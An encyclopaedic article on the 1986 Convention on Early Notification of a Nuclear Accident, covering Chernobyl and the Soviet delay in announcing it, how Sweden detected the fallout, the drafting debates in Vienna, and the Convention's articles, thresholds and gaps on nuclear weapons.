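# The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident

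## Chernobyl and the days of Soviet silence

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a treaty that obliges a state to warn other countries when an accident under its jurisdiction or control may send radioactive material across a border. States adopted it in Vienna on 26 September 1986, and it entered into force on 27 October. On 26 April, five months before the adoption, a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl in Ukraine, then part of the Soviet Union. The Soviet government did not announce the accident for almost three days, and by then the fallout had reached Scandinavia.

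Wind carries airborne radioactive material across borders within hours or days. A neighbouring government that gets a warning in time can tell people to stay indoors while the cloud passes, hand out iodine tablets, keep cows off the pasture and hold contaminated milk back from the shops. Most of these measures are cheap, and some work far better before the cloud arrives. Without a warning, the government must first detect the material, identify it and trace its source, while people are already breathing it.

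### Becquerels, sieverts and iodine tablets

Specialists call an escape of radioactive material from a plant a release, and they measure the amount of material in becquerels. One becquerel is one atomic decay per second, which is so small that figures usually come in thousands (kilobecquerels). The sievert measures the radiation dose to a person, weighted for the harm it can do. It is a large unit, and most people receive 2 to 3 thousandths of a sievert (millisieverts) a year from natural sources.

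The dose in sieverts from a given number of becquerels depends on the substance and how it reaches the body. Sweden's radiation authority had to settle such conversions within days in 1986. *Chernobyl* (1986), by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection, sets out the calculations. The institute estimated that a one-year-old would receive 1 sievert for every 5 million becquerels of iodine-131 swallowed. Its limit for milk, 2 kilobecquerels a litre, therefore meant a dose of 0.4 millisievert per litre. Where cows graze quickly becomes important in a radiation emergency because iodine-131 that falls on grass passes into their milk. The institute assumed that if 10 kilobecquerels fell on a square metre of ground, about 3 would stick to the grass and a litre of milk from cows grazing there would contain 2.

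Iodine-131 is the main danger in the first weeks. It loses half its activity every eight days, but the thyroid gland collects iodine, and small children can take in a lot of the radioactive kind through milk. A potassium iodide tablet fills the gland with harmless iodine, which keeps most of the radioactive iodine out if people take it in time. According to the medical review *Radiation exposure and thyroid cancer*, the tablet cuts uptake by more than 98% if taken several hours before the contamination arrives, by 90% if taken as it arrives, and by 50% if taken six hours after the accident.

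Governments deal with one another on nuclear matters mainly through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957. It had 113 member states by 1988, according to Cameron's *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl* (1988). It promotes civil nuclear power, inspects nuclear material to check that states are not diverting it to weapons, and publishes safety standards. In April 1986, no treaty required the Soviet Union to notify the IAEA of the Chernobyl accident.

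### From the explosion to the first statement

At 1.23 a.m. Moscow time (two hours ahead of Sweden) on Saturday 26 April, the plant's number 4 reactor surged to more than 100 times its usual operating power, according to Chemistry World's *Chernobyl disaster mystery solved*. The crew had disabled the automatic shutdown in preparation for a test of how long the turbines, spinning down after a loss of electricity, could keep powering the cooling pumps. Explosions tore the reactor open and started fires, and the wreck gave off radioactive gas and dust for some ten days. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 101* (2018), the American regulator Stephen Burns calls it the largest uncontrolled release from any civilian installation.

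Part of the cloud went north-west. Radiation began to rise at some of Sweden's 25 permanent measuring stations on Sunday 27 April, while rain washed radioactive material to the ground in parts of the country. The stations recorded continuously, but nobody noticed the rise. The radiation institute began to gather their data systematically only on Monday morning, after an alarm elsewhere.

At about half past seven on Monday 28 April, the operations manager at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on the coast north of Stockholm, learned that an employee's shoes had set off radiation detectors, according to the Kyiv Post. The radiation institute's August report describes the workers who set off the detectors as leaving the plant across open ground, whereas Snihs (1986), in *Consequences in Sweden of the Chernobyl accident*, describes them as arriving. The managers naturally assumed that one of their own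 reactors was leaking.

The plant's staff had practised for this. According to a log of the day from the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, they closed the gates, opened a command room inside the mountain and sent all but essential workers to a sports hall in a nearby village. Estimates of the number who left range from 600 to 800. Although measurements had already shown that the reactor blocks were clean, the company prepared to shut them down, ordered an oil-fired station to get ready as a replacement and planned to cut its power sales to Norway.

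The radiation institute heard from Forsmark at around 10 a.m. Swedish time and convened its emergency task force at 10.30. Soon afterwards the Studsvik research centre, about 200 kilometres down the coast, also reported abnormal readings, and its managers at first suspected one of their own laboratories. Colleagues in Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had abnormal readings too. At 12.15 the news reached Sweden's National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of air-sampling stations to detect nuclear weapons tests. Its scientists analysed the filter they had just taken from the Stockholm station and concluded from the proportions of radioactive substances that a reactor had failed somewhere. Weather calculations for that morning traced Stockholm's air back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. This ruled out every Swedish reactor, and by about 1 p.m. the radiation institute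 had a list of five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl.

Sweden had narrowed a puzzling alarm to a short list of possible sources in half a working day because it had maintained a military detection network built for another purpose. Few other countries had such a network. The Swedes still could not be sure, and that afternoon air force jets collected samples over the Baltic, partly to rule out the remote possibility that a reactor-powered satellite had fallen out of orbit.

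Meanwhile, a Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned the Soviet committee for the use of atomic energy, the electricity ministry and the committee for safety in the atomic power industry, Schmemann reported in *Soviet Announces Nuclear Accident at Electric Plant* for The New York Times. All three said they had no explanation. Then, at 9 p.m. Moscow time, a newsreader on Soviet television read a four-sentence statement from the Council of Ministers. The ministers said that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that measures were being taken, that the victims were receiving aid and that there was a government commission. They did not disclose when the accident had happened, what had escaped or where the wind was carrying it. The state news agency Tass then issued a dispatch about nuclear mishaps in the United States.

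| Moscow time | Swedish time | Hours since explosion | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 April, 01.23 | 25 April, 23.23 | 0 | The reactor explodes | Chemistry World |
| 27 April, hour unknown | 27 April, hour unknown | 25 to 49 | Radiation starts to rise at Swedish stations | Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection |
| 28 April, 09.30 | 28 April, 07.30 | 56 | Forsmark's operations manager hears about the shoes | Kyiv Post |
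| 28 April, 12.00 | 28 April, 10.00 | 59 | The radiation institute hears from Forsmark | Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection |
| 28 April, 15.00 | 28 April, 13.00 | 62 | Defence scientists trace the air to Soviet territory | Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection |
| 28 April, 21.00 | 28 April, 19.00 | 68 | The Soviet government announces the accident | Schmemann |

### What the lost hours were worth

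Sweden lost at least 25 hours, and perhaps as many as 49, in which it could have prepared before contaminated air arrived. It then spent up to a day and a half under the cloud without knowing it.

With a warning on the Saturday, the Swedish authorities could have kept cows indoors from the start, told people not to drink rainwater or eat fresh parsley and chives, and sent out measuring teams ahead of the rain. They took these steps from the Monday onwards, and the two lost days probably made little difference in Sweden. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection never thought iodine tablets necessary and judged the doses from the passing cloud to be negligible. High readings in dairy milk were around 0.2 kilobecquerels a litre, a tenth of the limit, though one sample from a single farm reached 2.9. In the worst-hit regions, the institute put the dose for the whole of 1986 at 4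 millisieverts for someone who spent eight hours a day outdoors. Most of that dose came from caesium on the ground, against which few measures were feasible.

But part of this was lucky timing. The grazing season had just begun in the south and had not yet begun further north. If the reactor had exploded in June, cows across the whole country would have been eating contaminated grass for a day or more before anyone there knew.

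The Soviet silence caused confusion in Sweden. A nuclear plant that had no fault sent its staff away, and as many as 2,000 calls a day jammed the radiation institute's switchboard. The institute's officials had to revise their first estimates in public as data came in, and they found that complete openness did not always make people believe them.

Poland, which borders Ukraine, is the stronger case because its authorities did turn to iodine. According to the review *Managing Terrorism or Accidental Nuclear Errors, Preparing for Iodine-131 Emergencies*, the Polish government ordered potassium iodide three days after the accident. In certain areas, 75% of children received it within 24 hours of the decision, and the campaign eventually reached 95% of Polish children and 23% of the whole population. Among people who took it in those first 24 hours, the tablets cut the projected thyroid dose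 by nearly 40%. This was a real achievement, but well below the 90% or more that a tablet can achieve when taken at the right time. The two figures are not quite comparable, since Poles went on taking in radioactive iodine for days. Still, Poland's distance from the reactor had given it time to act, and Moscow's silence used up much of that time. Tablets on 27 April would surely have done more than tablets on 29 April.

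### What Moscow held back

On 28 April the Politburo, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, heard details of the accident that the statement left out. *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986) is an English translation of a surviving working copy of the minutes, from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that collects once-secret government papers. Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary in charge of energy, told the members that the fourth reactor was lost, that 130 people had radiation poisoning and that only 5,000 of the nearby town's 45,000 residents remained. Nikolai Ryzhkov, the prime minister, added that the cloud had reached Vilnius, in Soviet Lithuania, the day before.

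By the next morning, the leadership knew that the accident was more serious. *April 29, 1986 Politburo Session Notes*, by Politburo member Vorotnikov (1986), records Dolgikh calling the situation at the plant "catastrophic" and the reactor practically destroyed. That same day, a crisis group under Ryzhkov approved three different texts about the accident, one for the press, one for the leaders of "a number of capitalist countries" and one for the leaders of a number of socialist countries (National Security Archive, *Protocol #1*, 1986, item 10). A Soviet diplomat delivered a message in Washington that afternoon.

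Sweden had raised the alarm, and Soviet representatives asked its authorities how to put out a burning graphite reactor, according to UPI's *Soviets ask Swedish help in extinguishing reactor fire* (1986). But officials in Moscow refused to give the Swedish ambassador and several other Western envoys any more information, the Otago Daily Times reported. On 1 May the US government still had "no firm official information on casualties, on evacuation of population", according to a statement at the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (1986).

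Other governments were concerned about their students and tourists in Ukraine. The American embassy in Moscow sent a diplomatic note on 30 April to ask about the danger. Two weeks later it reported in a cable, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Gorbachev Speeches [Chernobyl, May 1986]* (1986), that the Soviet foreign ministry had replied that it considered Kiev safe for tourists. The embassy thought this "disingenuous at best". The same cable mentions more than 20 Indian students in the Kiev area, none of whom had asked to leave.

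The hospital figures are the clearest example of what stayed secret. Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist who became a member of the Soviet parliament, copied the crisis group's protocols in 1991, and extracts appear in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019). On 12 May the group recorded 10,198 people in hospital for examination or treatment, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness. Two days later Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, told television viewers that 299 people were in hospital with radiation sickness. That number was fairly close to the group's, but he did not mention the roughly 10,000 other patients. Yaroshinskaya's commentary goes too far in places (a dose of 1 sievert does not "guarantee" cancer), but the protocols are the group's own records.

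The Soviet government's silence also led outsiders to disbelieve it when it told the truth. It reported two deaths, which was correct for the first day, but according to an American memo in the same collection, the whole US intelligence community found that figure "preposterous".

### Why Moscow kept quiet

Soviet leaders were poorly informed at first. In the National Security Archive's *Urgent Report* (1986), written on 26 April, the energy ministry told the party leadership that the fire was out by 3.30 a.m., that staff were cooling the reactor, and that health officials saw no need to evacuate the town. The plant's director had told Moscow that the reactor was undamaged. Gorbachev (2011), in *Chernobyl 25 years later*, recalls hearing only of a "breakdown" that morning, learning on the 27th that there had been an explosion and a release, and getting more concrete facts on the 28th. The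 main story holds up, although some of the article's dates are wrong. It places the Forsmark alarm within hours of the accident, but Swedish records put it more than two days later.

Bad information explains much of the Soviet silence on Saturday, less of it on Sunday, and almost none of it on Monday. That day the prime minister could tell colleagues how far the cloud had spread, while three agencies told a Swedish diplomat that they had no explanation. The people who took the diplomat's calls may have been honest, since Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, remarked at the Politburo meeting that "only a small circle of people" knew of the accident. If the government had kept its own nuclear officials uninformed, they could not have warned anyone.

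The Soviet habit of secrecy also contributed to the silence. Schmemann noted that this was the first nuclear accident the Soviet Union had officially disclosed, although Western experts knew of at least two earlier ones, including a chemical explosion at a waste dump in the Urals in 1957. In a 2011 article, Gorbachev blamed the "closed nature and secrecy" of the industry for much of the trouble. The Soviet journalist Vladimir Gubarev wrote to the party's Central Committee after the accident that the radiation levels in the town had been clear within an hour, but that local officials had been unable to act without orders from Moscow. Yaroshinskaya is more critical, arguing that the regime classified everything from the beginning and kept lying for years. The protocols support her view for the weeks after 28 April, but the evidence from the first weekend fits confusion at least as well as deliberate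 concealment.

When the Politburo discussed the accident on 28 April, its members were concerned with panic at home, reputation abroad and customers. Gorbachev and several others wanted a statement quickly. Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic". Anatoly Dobrynin, for decades the ambassador in Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Gromyko suggested telling the country's "friends" because they bought Soviet reactors, and Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public came first. Nobody, at least in the published record, proposed warning the countries downwind so that they could protect their people.

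No one had a routine for admitting such an accident either. The historian Zubok writes in *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster* that the explosion took technicians, scientists and bureaucrats "completely by surprise". Gorbachev's aide Chernyaev recorded his remarks at a Politburo session that July in *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986). Gorbachev recalled a newspaper article that had presented nuclear energy as a benchmark of safety, and complained that when the accident came "nothing was ready", not even the supply of radiation meters.

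Gorbachev (1986) gave a quite different, official Soviet account in his televised address of 14 May, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению (Чернобыль)*. He said that as soon as the leadership had reliable initial information, it had shared it with the Soviet people and sent it to foreign governments through diplomatic channels. He called the complaints about missing information an invention, part of an "unbridled" anti-Soviet campaign by the United States and its allies. He added that the Americans had taken ten days to inform their own Congress about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and months to inform the world.

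The dates contradict that last charge. The Three Mile Island accident began on 28 March 1979, the state's governor gave public safety advice on 30 March, and President Carter visited the plant on 1 April. The claim about reliable information may have been sincere, since the Soviet leadership did send messages to foreign capitals on the fourth day, once it was sure of its facts. But a neighbouring country downwind needs to be told on the first day, when the facts are still doubtful.

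### Why no rule required a warning

Before the Soviet announcement on 28 April, Sweden's energy minister, Birgitta Dahl, said that whoever had caused the contamination was breaking international agreements on warnings and exchange of information. Two days later the White House called on Moscow "to fulfil its international obligations", according to Western agency reports that the Bulgarian news agency BTA relayed in its confidential bulletins. It is hard to see which agreements they meant, and no government later brought a legal claim. Few binding international rules applied to nuclear plant safety.

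Aviation and shipping had long had such rules. In the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), three IAEA lawyers, Johan Rautenbach, Wolfram Tonhauser and Anthony Wetherall, find the difference unsurprising because aircraft and ships, unlike power stations, move between jurisdictions. Governments had treated the safety of nuclear power stations as a domestic matter.

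In the mid-1960s, states tried to negotiate a multilateral agreement through the IAEA on help in a nuclear emergency, but gave it up as unattainable. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden had signed a mutual assistance agreement with the IAEA in October 1963. These four countries detected the fallout in 1986, but their agreement could not bind the Soviet Union.

The accident at Three Mile Island revived the idea. A valve stuck open, misleading instrument readings kept the operators from noticing, and part of the reactor core melted. The release was small, with a dose of about 1 millisievert at the edge of the site, and no significant radioactivity crossed a border. In June 1979 the IAEA's Board of Governors added the exchange of safety information and mutual emergency assistance to the agency's programme. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States then asked the Board to have government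 representatives draft a convention on safety co-operation and emergency assistance. Sweden had therefore been pressing for a treaty in this field some years before the cloud from Chernobyl reached it.

A group of experts met in the summer of 1982 and agreed that a binding agreement would be useful, but the prevailing view was that negotiating one would take too long. Advisory guidelines could come first and might later serve as a basis for a treaty. The experts' work led to two documents, which the IAEA published as information circulars. INFCIRC/310, from 1984, covers arrangements for mutual assistance. INFCIRC/321, from 1985, was more relevant to the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. It covers joint planning, the exchange of information, and which events a state should report when radioactive material may cross a border. States could copy either text into agreements with their neighbours,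 but the guidelines themselves were not legally binding.

The stated reason governments stopped there was time. Cameron sees a deeper reason that outlived Chernobyl, which was states' determination to keep control over nuclear matters at the national level. Three Mile Island had done little to weaken that attitude because the accident had harmed no other country. It seems that most governments could imagine having to report an embarrassing accident of their own, but few had yet had to wait for another state to report one.

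Chernobyl changed that within weeks. On 5 May the leaders of the seven large industrial democracies, meeting in Tokyo, publicly urged the Soviet government to provide the information it had so far failed to give. By then Moscow had invited Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, to come and hear an explanation. In his speech of 14 May, after the accusations, Gorbachev proposed an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy, including a system for prompt notification of accidents at nuclear plants, especially those that released radioactive material. He also asked for a special conference in Vienna, more resources for the IAEA and a larger role for the United Nations and its health and environment bodies.

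The American government rejected the charges but welcomed the proposal. In its reply the same day, it declared strong support for "prompt reporting on accidents" (Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, 1986). In a June letter to Blix, which the IAEA circulated to its members, Gorbachev wrote that safe nuclear power should become a "universal international obligation of all States". The two governments that could most easily have blocked a treaty now both wanted one. The experts whom the IAEA invited to draft it in July could start from the guidelines of 1984 and 1985.

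## What the Convention requires and when it applies

On 21 May 1986 the IAEA's Board of Governors decided to call in experts to draft a notification treaty, and four months later the member states adopted the Convention. That is very fast for a treaty, and the text shows signs of haste. The drafters specified fairly exactly what a state must send after an accident and to whom, but they were much vaguer about how serious the accident has to be, and they let each government decide whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

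### A summer of drafting

Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, chaired by the Dutch ambassador van Gorkom. Working from drafts by the IAEA's staff, they produced the Convention and a companion treaty on how states help one another after a nuclear accident. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains both drafts, five wider versions of Article 1 that the group did not adopt, and the minutes of the final meeting. The minutes are unusually frank because van Gorkom invited the delegations to record their complaints before he asked for approval.

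The hardest argument was over military accidents. On 11 August Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed requiring states to report any nuclear accident or radiological emergency on their territory or in activities under their control, which would have covered nuclear weapons. Iran also submitted a version that named weapons and weapons tests. The United States accepted neither. Its expert argued that the Convention should concentrate on reactors and fuel plants, which posed the greatest risk to the public, and that weapons accidents were too small a hazard to need a detailed treaty obligation. He also cited national security. He said that until the day before the final meeting he had been instructed to oppose any inclusion of weapons, even an implicit one.

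Australia's expert recalled that only three of the five nuclear-weapon states had favoured broad coverage at the start, and Iran's expert complained that the same two countries had repeatedly blocked proposals. Neither named the two countries, but one was plainly the United States and the other was probably the United Kingdom, whose expert said the eventual compromise was fully in line with the position she had often set out.

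India's expert answered both American arguments. If weapons accidents were so unlikely, the expert argued, the nuclear-weapon states would have almost nothing to report and could safely accept the duty. They were also being asked only for immediate word that an accident had happened, not for secrets. The first point seems right. The second is weaker because a notification under the Convention includes the nature of the accident and its exact location, and a missile submarine's location is secret.

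On the morning of 15 August, the last day, several experts asked van Gorkom to try once more. By the afternoon he had agreement on one extra sentence, now Article 3, which says that states "may notify" of accidents that Article 1 does not cover. That was enough for a consensus, which Spain joined after repeatedly threatening to stay out of the Convention. India joined too, although its expert said that the drafts had "congenital defects" and would let some countries get away with what they wanted. The experts approved both texts, and the meeting closed less than two hours after it had opened.

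The IAEA's General Conference, in which all its member states sit, adopted the treaties at a special session in September. Some 60 states had signed by the time Blix reported to the UN General Assembly that autumn, according to the United Nations record. The Convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, a number that Argentina's expert had found worryingly low. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway consented by signature alone on the first day, according to the list of parties in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, so the Convention entered into force a month later. It began with very few members, and most of the large nuclear powers took longer to join. It bound the Soviet Union from January 1987, the United States from October 1988 and the United Kingdom from March 1990.

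Watanabe reported in a 1987 article, *Multilateral conventions*, that the United Nations Environment Programme had already proposed treaties on the same pattern as the Convention for chemical accidents.

### The four tests in Article 1

The treaty text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) has 17 articles. Article 1 defines the accidents that a State Party (a state bound by the Convention) must report. To qualify, an accident must meet all four tests in the article's first sentence.

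To begin with, the accident must involve a facility or activity on a list of six. The list comprises:

- any nuclear reactor "wherever located"
- any nuclear fuel cycle facility, such as a plant that makes or reprocesses fuel
- any radioactive waste management facility
- the transport and storage of nuclear fuels or radioactive wastes
- the manufacture, use, storage, disposal and transport of radioisotopes (radioactive substances) for agriculture, industry, medicine and related research
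- the use of radioisotopes to generate power in space objects.

The facility may belong to the state itself or to people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. Moser (1989, reprinted in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's 2006 volume) interprets this to mean that the duty to notify falls on the state that owns or registers a ship or aircraft, and on the state that launched a satellite.

The words "wherever located" bring in reactors on warships and at military sites. Moser reads the list as covering both civil and military use. Blix took the same view at the special session, where, according to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), he said that accidents in military installations "were also to be reported", since it makes no difference to a neighbouring country who runs a reactor. According to Switzerland's expert, no multilateral agreement had covered military nuclear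 facilities before. The list does not include nuclear weapons.

The Convention does not define "accident". Moser takes it to mean an event that happens suddenly or within a very short time, whether or not it was foreseeable. Australia's expert told the drafters that his government understood the word to include sabotage and terrorist attacks. If it covered only mishaps, the Convention would not require a state to report an attack on one of its reactors, even though the radioactive cloud would be just as dangerous.

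A release of radioactive material must also be occurring or "likely to occur", so the duty can begin before anything has escaped. Moser points out that when a release is not certain, it must be probable. If a reactor loses its cooling for ten minutes and the operators restore it with hours to spare, the state does not have to report it under Article 1.

The accident must also have resulted, or be such that it "may result", in an international transboundary release, meaning that radioactive material crosses a border. This standard is lower because the crossing need only be possible. The Netherlands' expert noted that the wording was flawed because material can affect another state without crossing an international boundary in the legal sense. The proposal of 11 August had partly avoided this problem by also covering areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. The adopted text does not cover contamination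 that stays on the high seas and threatens no state.

Finally, the transboundary release must be one that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The drafters again chose a weak verb, "could", but did not define "radiological safety significance".

### A threshold with no number

Article 1 gives no dose, quantity in becquerels or example of a significant release. Experts from Canada, Portugal, Switzerland and Austria objected in the final meeting, and several asked the IAEA's governing bodies to clarify the phrase. Switzerland's expert predicted that countries would interpret it very differently, as they had done with the international radiation protection limits that spring. Blix told the special session that the iodine-131 level at which authorities considered milk unfit to drink in 1986 ranged from 20 becquerels in the West German state of Hesse to 2,000 in the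 United Kingdom and Sweden, with limits of 370 in Austria, 500 in Hungary and 1,000 in Poland.

The state where the accident happens applies the tests. Italy's expert complained that the duty would arise only if that state judged both that the accident had effects across a border and that they were significant there. The Netherlands' expert made a similar complaint but said that the judgement lay with that state only "in the first instance". No article gives the IAEA or a neighbouring government the power to overrule that judgement while the accident is under way.

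Article 6 lets an affected State Party ask for more information or for consultations. But only a state that is already providing follow-up information has to answer, and then only "as far as is reasonably practicable". A government that has shared no information has no duty to reply under this article.

On 14 August Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a better trigger, under which a state would also have to notify whenever a release had led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Other governments can check whether this has happened, because the evacuation of a town cannot stay secret for long. Neighbouring states also want early notice of such an accident, because the wind may change and carry the release towards them. Some experts replied that the proposal went beyond the Board's instructions. Italy's expert disagreed, pointing out that the Board had asked for notification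 of accidents with "possible transboundary effects" and had not mentioned their radiological significance.

The proposal failed, but parts of it survive as interpretations. The Netherlands accepted Article 1 on the understanding that an accident counts as significant abroad if it sets off an extensive response outside the plant at home. Australia wanted a presumption in favour of notifying when in doubt. A government that wanted to stay silent could ignore these statements, since each came from a single delegation. Sweden's expert expected neighbours to write exact trigger levels into their own agreements, which Article 9 encourages. Numerical criteria now also exist in practice, but they are not part of the Convention.

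A numerical threshold would not have solved everything. In the first hours nobody knows how much radioactive material has escaped, and a state could wait for measurements before admitting that it had passed the limit. The Convention's vague wording allows a cautious government to notify on suspicion, but it gives an embarrassed government just as much room to find reasons not to.

### Two invented accidents

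Two cases show the difference. Suppose a power reactor 30 kilometres from a border loses its cooling, and the operators expect to have to vent radioactive steam within six hours. A wind of 5 metres a second is blowing towards the border and would carry the cloud there in about an hour and 40 minutes. Forecasters think people outdoors on the far side could receive 20 millisieverts in two days, which is seven to ten years' worth of natural radiation.

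Suppose a laboratory that makes iodine-131 for hospitals discovers that a filter has failed. Some iodine has drifted over the border, 60 kilometres away, and about 500 becquerels have fallen on each square metre of pasture. Milk from cows grazing there would contain about 100 becquerels a litre, by the ratio the Swedish radiation institute used in 1986. A one-year-old who drank a litre every day until the iodine had decayed would receive roughly 0.2 millisievert, about a month's worth of natural radiation.

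| Test in Article 1 | Reactor without cooling | Leak at the iodine laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Listed facility or activity | Yes, a nuclear reactor | Yes, manufacture of radioisotopes for medicine |
| Release occurs or is likely | Likely within six hours | Has occurred |
| Has crossed a border or may do so | May cross in under two hours after venting | Has crossed |
| Could be of radiological safety significance for another State | Yes, by any country's standard | Depends on whose standard applies |

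The reactor accident meets all the Convention's conditions for notification while all the radioactive material is still inside the building, so the state must notify at once. If it waits for the venting, its neighbour loses most of its time to prepare.

The laboratory easily meets the first three tests. The fourth depends on whose limits are used. The contamination is insignificant under the British, Swedish, Polish, Hungarian or Austrian milk limits of 1986, but it is five times Hesse's limit of 20 becquerels. The Convention's wording is significance "for another State", so the receiving country's standard arguably ought to count. But the state with the leak makes the judgement, and it will naturally use its own rules. The Dutch test does not help, since nobody has been evacuated or sheltered. Under Australia's presumption, the state should notify. It could also send a notice under Article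 3 without conceding that it had to. This would have little downside, and the neighbour would learn why its monitoring stations had picked up iodine.

### What a state must send and how quickly

Once an accident passes the tests, Article 2 requires the state to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and, directly or through the IAEA, the countries that the accident affects or may affect. The notification must give the nature of the accident, its time and, "where appropriate", its exact location. The state must then "promptly" provide the follow-up information that other countries need to protect people.

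The Convention sets no deadline in hours for either "forthwith" or "promptly". The natural reading is that "forthwith" means at once, with no time to investigate, while "promptly" allows time to collect data. Not knowing the cause or size of a release is therefore no excuse for delaying the notification, which requires neither. Gorbachev's defence that Moscow had waited only for reliable information would fail under Article 2(a).

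Article 5 lists eight kinds of follow-up information:

1. the time, location and nature of the accident
2. the facility or activity involved
3. the known or assumed cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
4. the general characteristics of the release, including its quantity, its composition, its probable physical and chemical form and its effective height
5. current and forecast weather and water conditions
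6. the results of environmental monitoring
7. the protective measures taken or planned outside the site
8. the predicted behaviour of the release over time.

A neighbouring authority needs most of this to calculate where the material will land. The effective height matters, for example, because winds higher up can blow in a different direction from those at ground level. According to Moser, the Chernobyl fire threw radioactive material some 1,500 metres up. The seventh item shows how serious the people closest to the accident think the danger is. If they are evacuating villages, the neighbour can infer that the danger may be serious even when the other figures are poor.

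The state must provide the listed data only "as then available" to it, so it does not breach the Convention if it has no forecast. It must add further information "at appropriate intervals" until the emergency ends. Article 5 covers only data that bear on the spread of the material or on protecting people, so a state does not have to hand over the reactor's design. The American expert approved of this restriction.

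Under Article 5(3), recipients may use the follow-up information without restriction unless the sender provides it in confidence. Argentina's expert complained that the paragraph had begun as a promise of good faith, under which states would use the data to protect health and would not exploit it for political or commercial ends, but had become a secrecy clause that might hinder legitimate use. He had a point, because the Convention does not say whether a government may use figures it received in confidence to warn its own public. The exception applies only to follow-up information, however, so a state cannot send the notification itself in confidence, and the IAEA has to pass it on.

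France went further and claimed that a state implicitly keeps the right to withhold information that might endanger its national security, though Articles 1 to 10 contain no such provision. Since the first message includes so few facts, the claim would matter most for accidents at military reactors, where even the location may be sensitive.

### The relay in Vienna

Article 4 sets the same two time requirements for the IAEA. It must forthwith pass a notification on to States Parties, its own member states, other states that the accident may affect and relevant international organisations. It must promptly supply the follow-up information to any of those parties, members and organisations that ask for it. The IAEA thus acts as what Blix called a clearing-house. Article 4 does not require it to check a notification, take measurements or seek information from a government that has not reported.

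Argentina's expert identified a gap in this arrangement. A country that is neither a State Party nor an IAEA member can receive the first warning through the IAEA, but Article 4(b) gives it no right to request follow-up information from the agency. The state that had the accident must still give it the data under Article 2(b), so the gap matters only if that state sends everything through the IAEA and relies on the agency to pass it on. North Korea is in roughly this position today because it signed the Convention in 1986 but never ratified it, and left the IAEA in 1994.

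The same expert regretted the loss of an article under which affected countries would have reported their own contamination readings to the IAEA for others to use. The drafters dropped it because they feared that information from two sources would overlap. This looks like a mistake, because foreign measurements were the only early evidence of the accident in April 1986. Under the Convention, the state with the accident supplies the information, and a country that detects unexplained fallout has no duty to tell anyone.

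Article 7 requires each State Party to name a point of contact and its competent authorities, the national bodies that issue and receive notifications. These points of contact, and the IAEA's own, must be available continuously. States must promptly report changes to the IAEA, which keeps and circulates the list. This is perhaps the Convention's most useful article, given that in 1986 a Swedish diplomat in Moscow telephoned three Soviet agencies and learned nothing.

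Article 8 requires the IAEA, if asked, to look into setting up a radiation monitoring system in a country that has no nuclear activities of its own and borders one that has an active nuclear programme but has not joined the Convention. The drafters evidently feared that some nuclear states would stay out. Few did, and it is hard to name a country that could use Article 8 now. Article 9 allows neighbours to make closer arrangements, and Article 10 keeps their other agreements in force. Articles 11 to 17 deal with disputes, membership and formalities, and a state may opt out of the compulsory ways of settling disputes.

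### Nuclear weapons and the promises of 1986

Article 3 allows states to give notice of accidents outside Article 1 "with a view to minimizing the radiological consequences". It therefore covers small accidents such as the laboratory leak, but the drafters wrote it for accidents involving nuclear weapons. The Convention does not require a state to report the crash of a bomber carrying nuclear bombs, even if the crash scatters plutonium over a neighbouring country's fields.

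At the end of the August meeting van Gorkom appealed to the five nuclear-weapon states to fill this gap with public statements at the special session. What they said, in August and September, differed in strength:

| State | Statement | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| China | Prepared to notify of nuclear accidents caused by nuclear weapons | Voluntary, in line with Article 3 |
| France | Would have preferred the Convention to cover all nuclear accidents | In August it made no explicit promise and claimed a national security exception |
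| Soviet Union | Prepared to notify of all nuclear accidents that risk a transboundary release | In August it spoke of nuclear explosions as well as weapons accidents |
| United Kingdom | Would inform the IAEA and the states at risk of accidents at its military installations | Repeated in writing in 1990, for military "facilities or equipment" |
| United States | Would notify of any other nuclear accident with actual or possible transboundary effects | Voluntary, "as a matter of national policy" |

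Other governments relied on these statements when they joined. Egypt in 1988 and Sri Lanka in 1991 declared that they read the Convention in the light of official declarations by all five, France included, and both described the commitment as voluntary. When India ratified in January 1988, it declared that the Convention had "serious and inherent defects" because it treated nuclear-weapon states differently from other states. India said it was joining only in view of the five powers' "solemn assurances", and that its policy was to give such public declarations the same validity as other international commitments. Mauritius and Saudi Arabia also complained when they joined that the Convention left out nuclear weapons.

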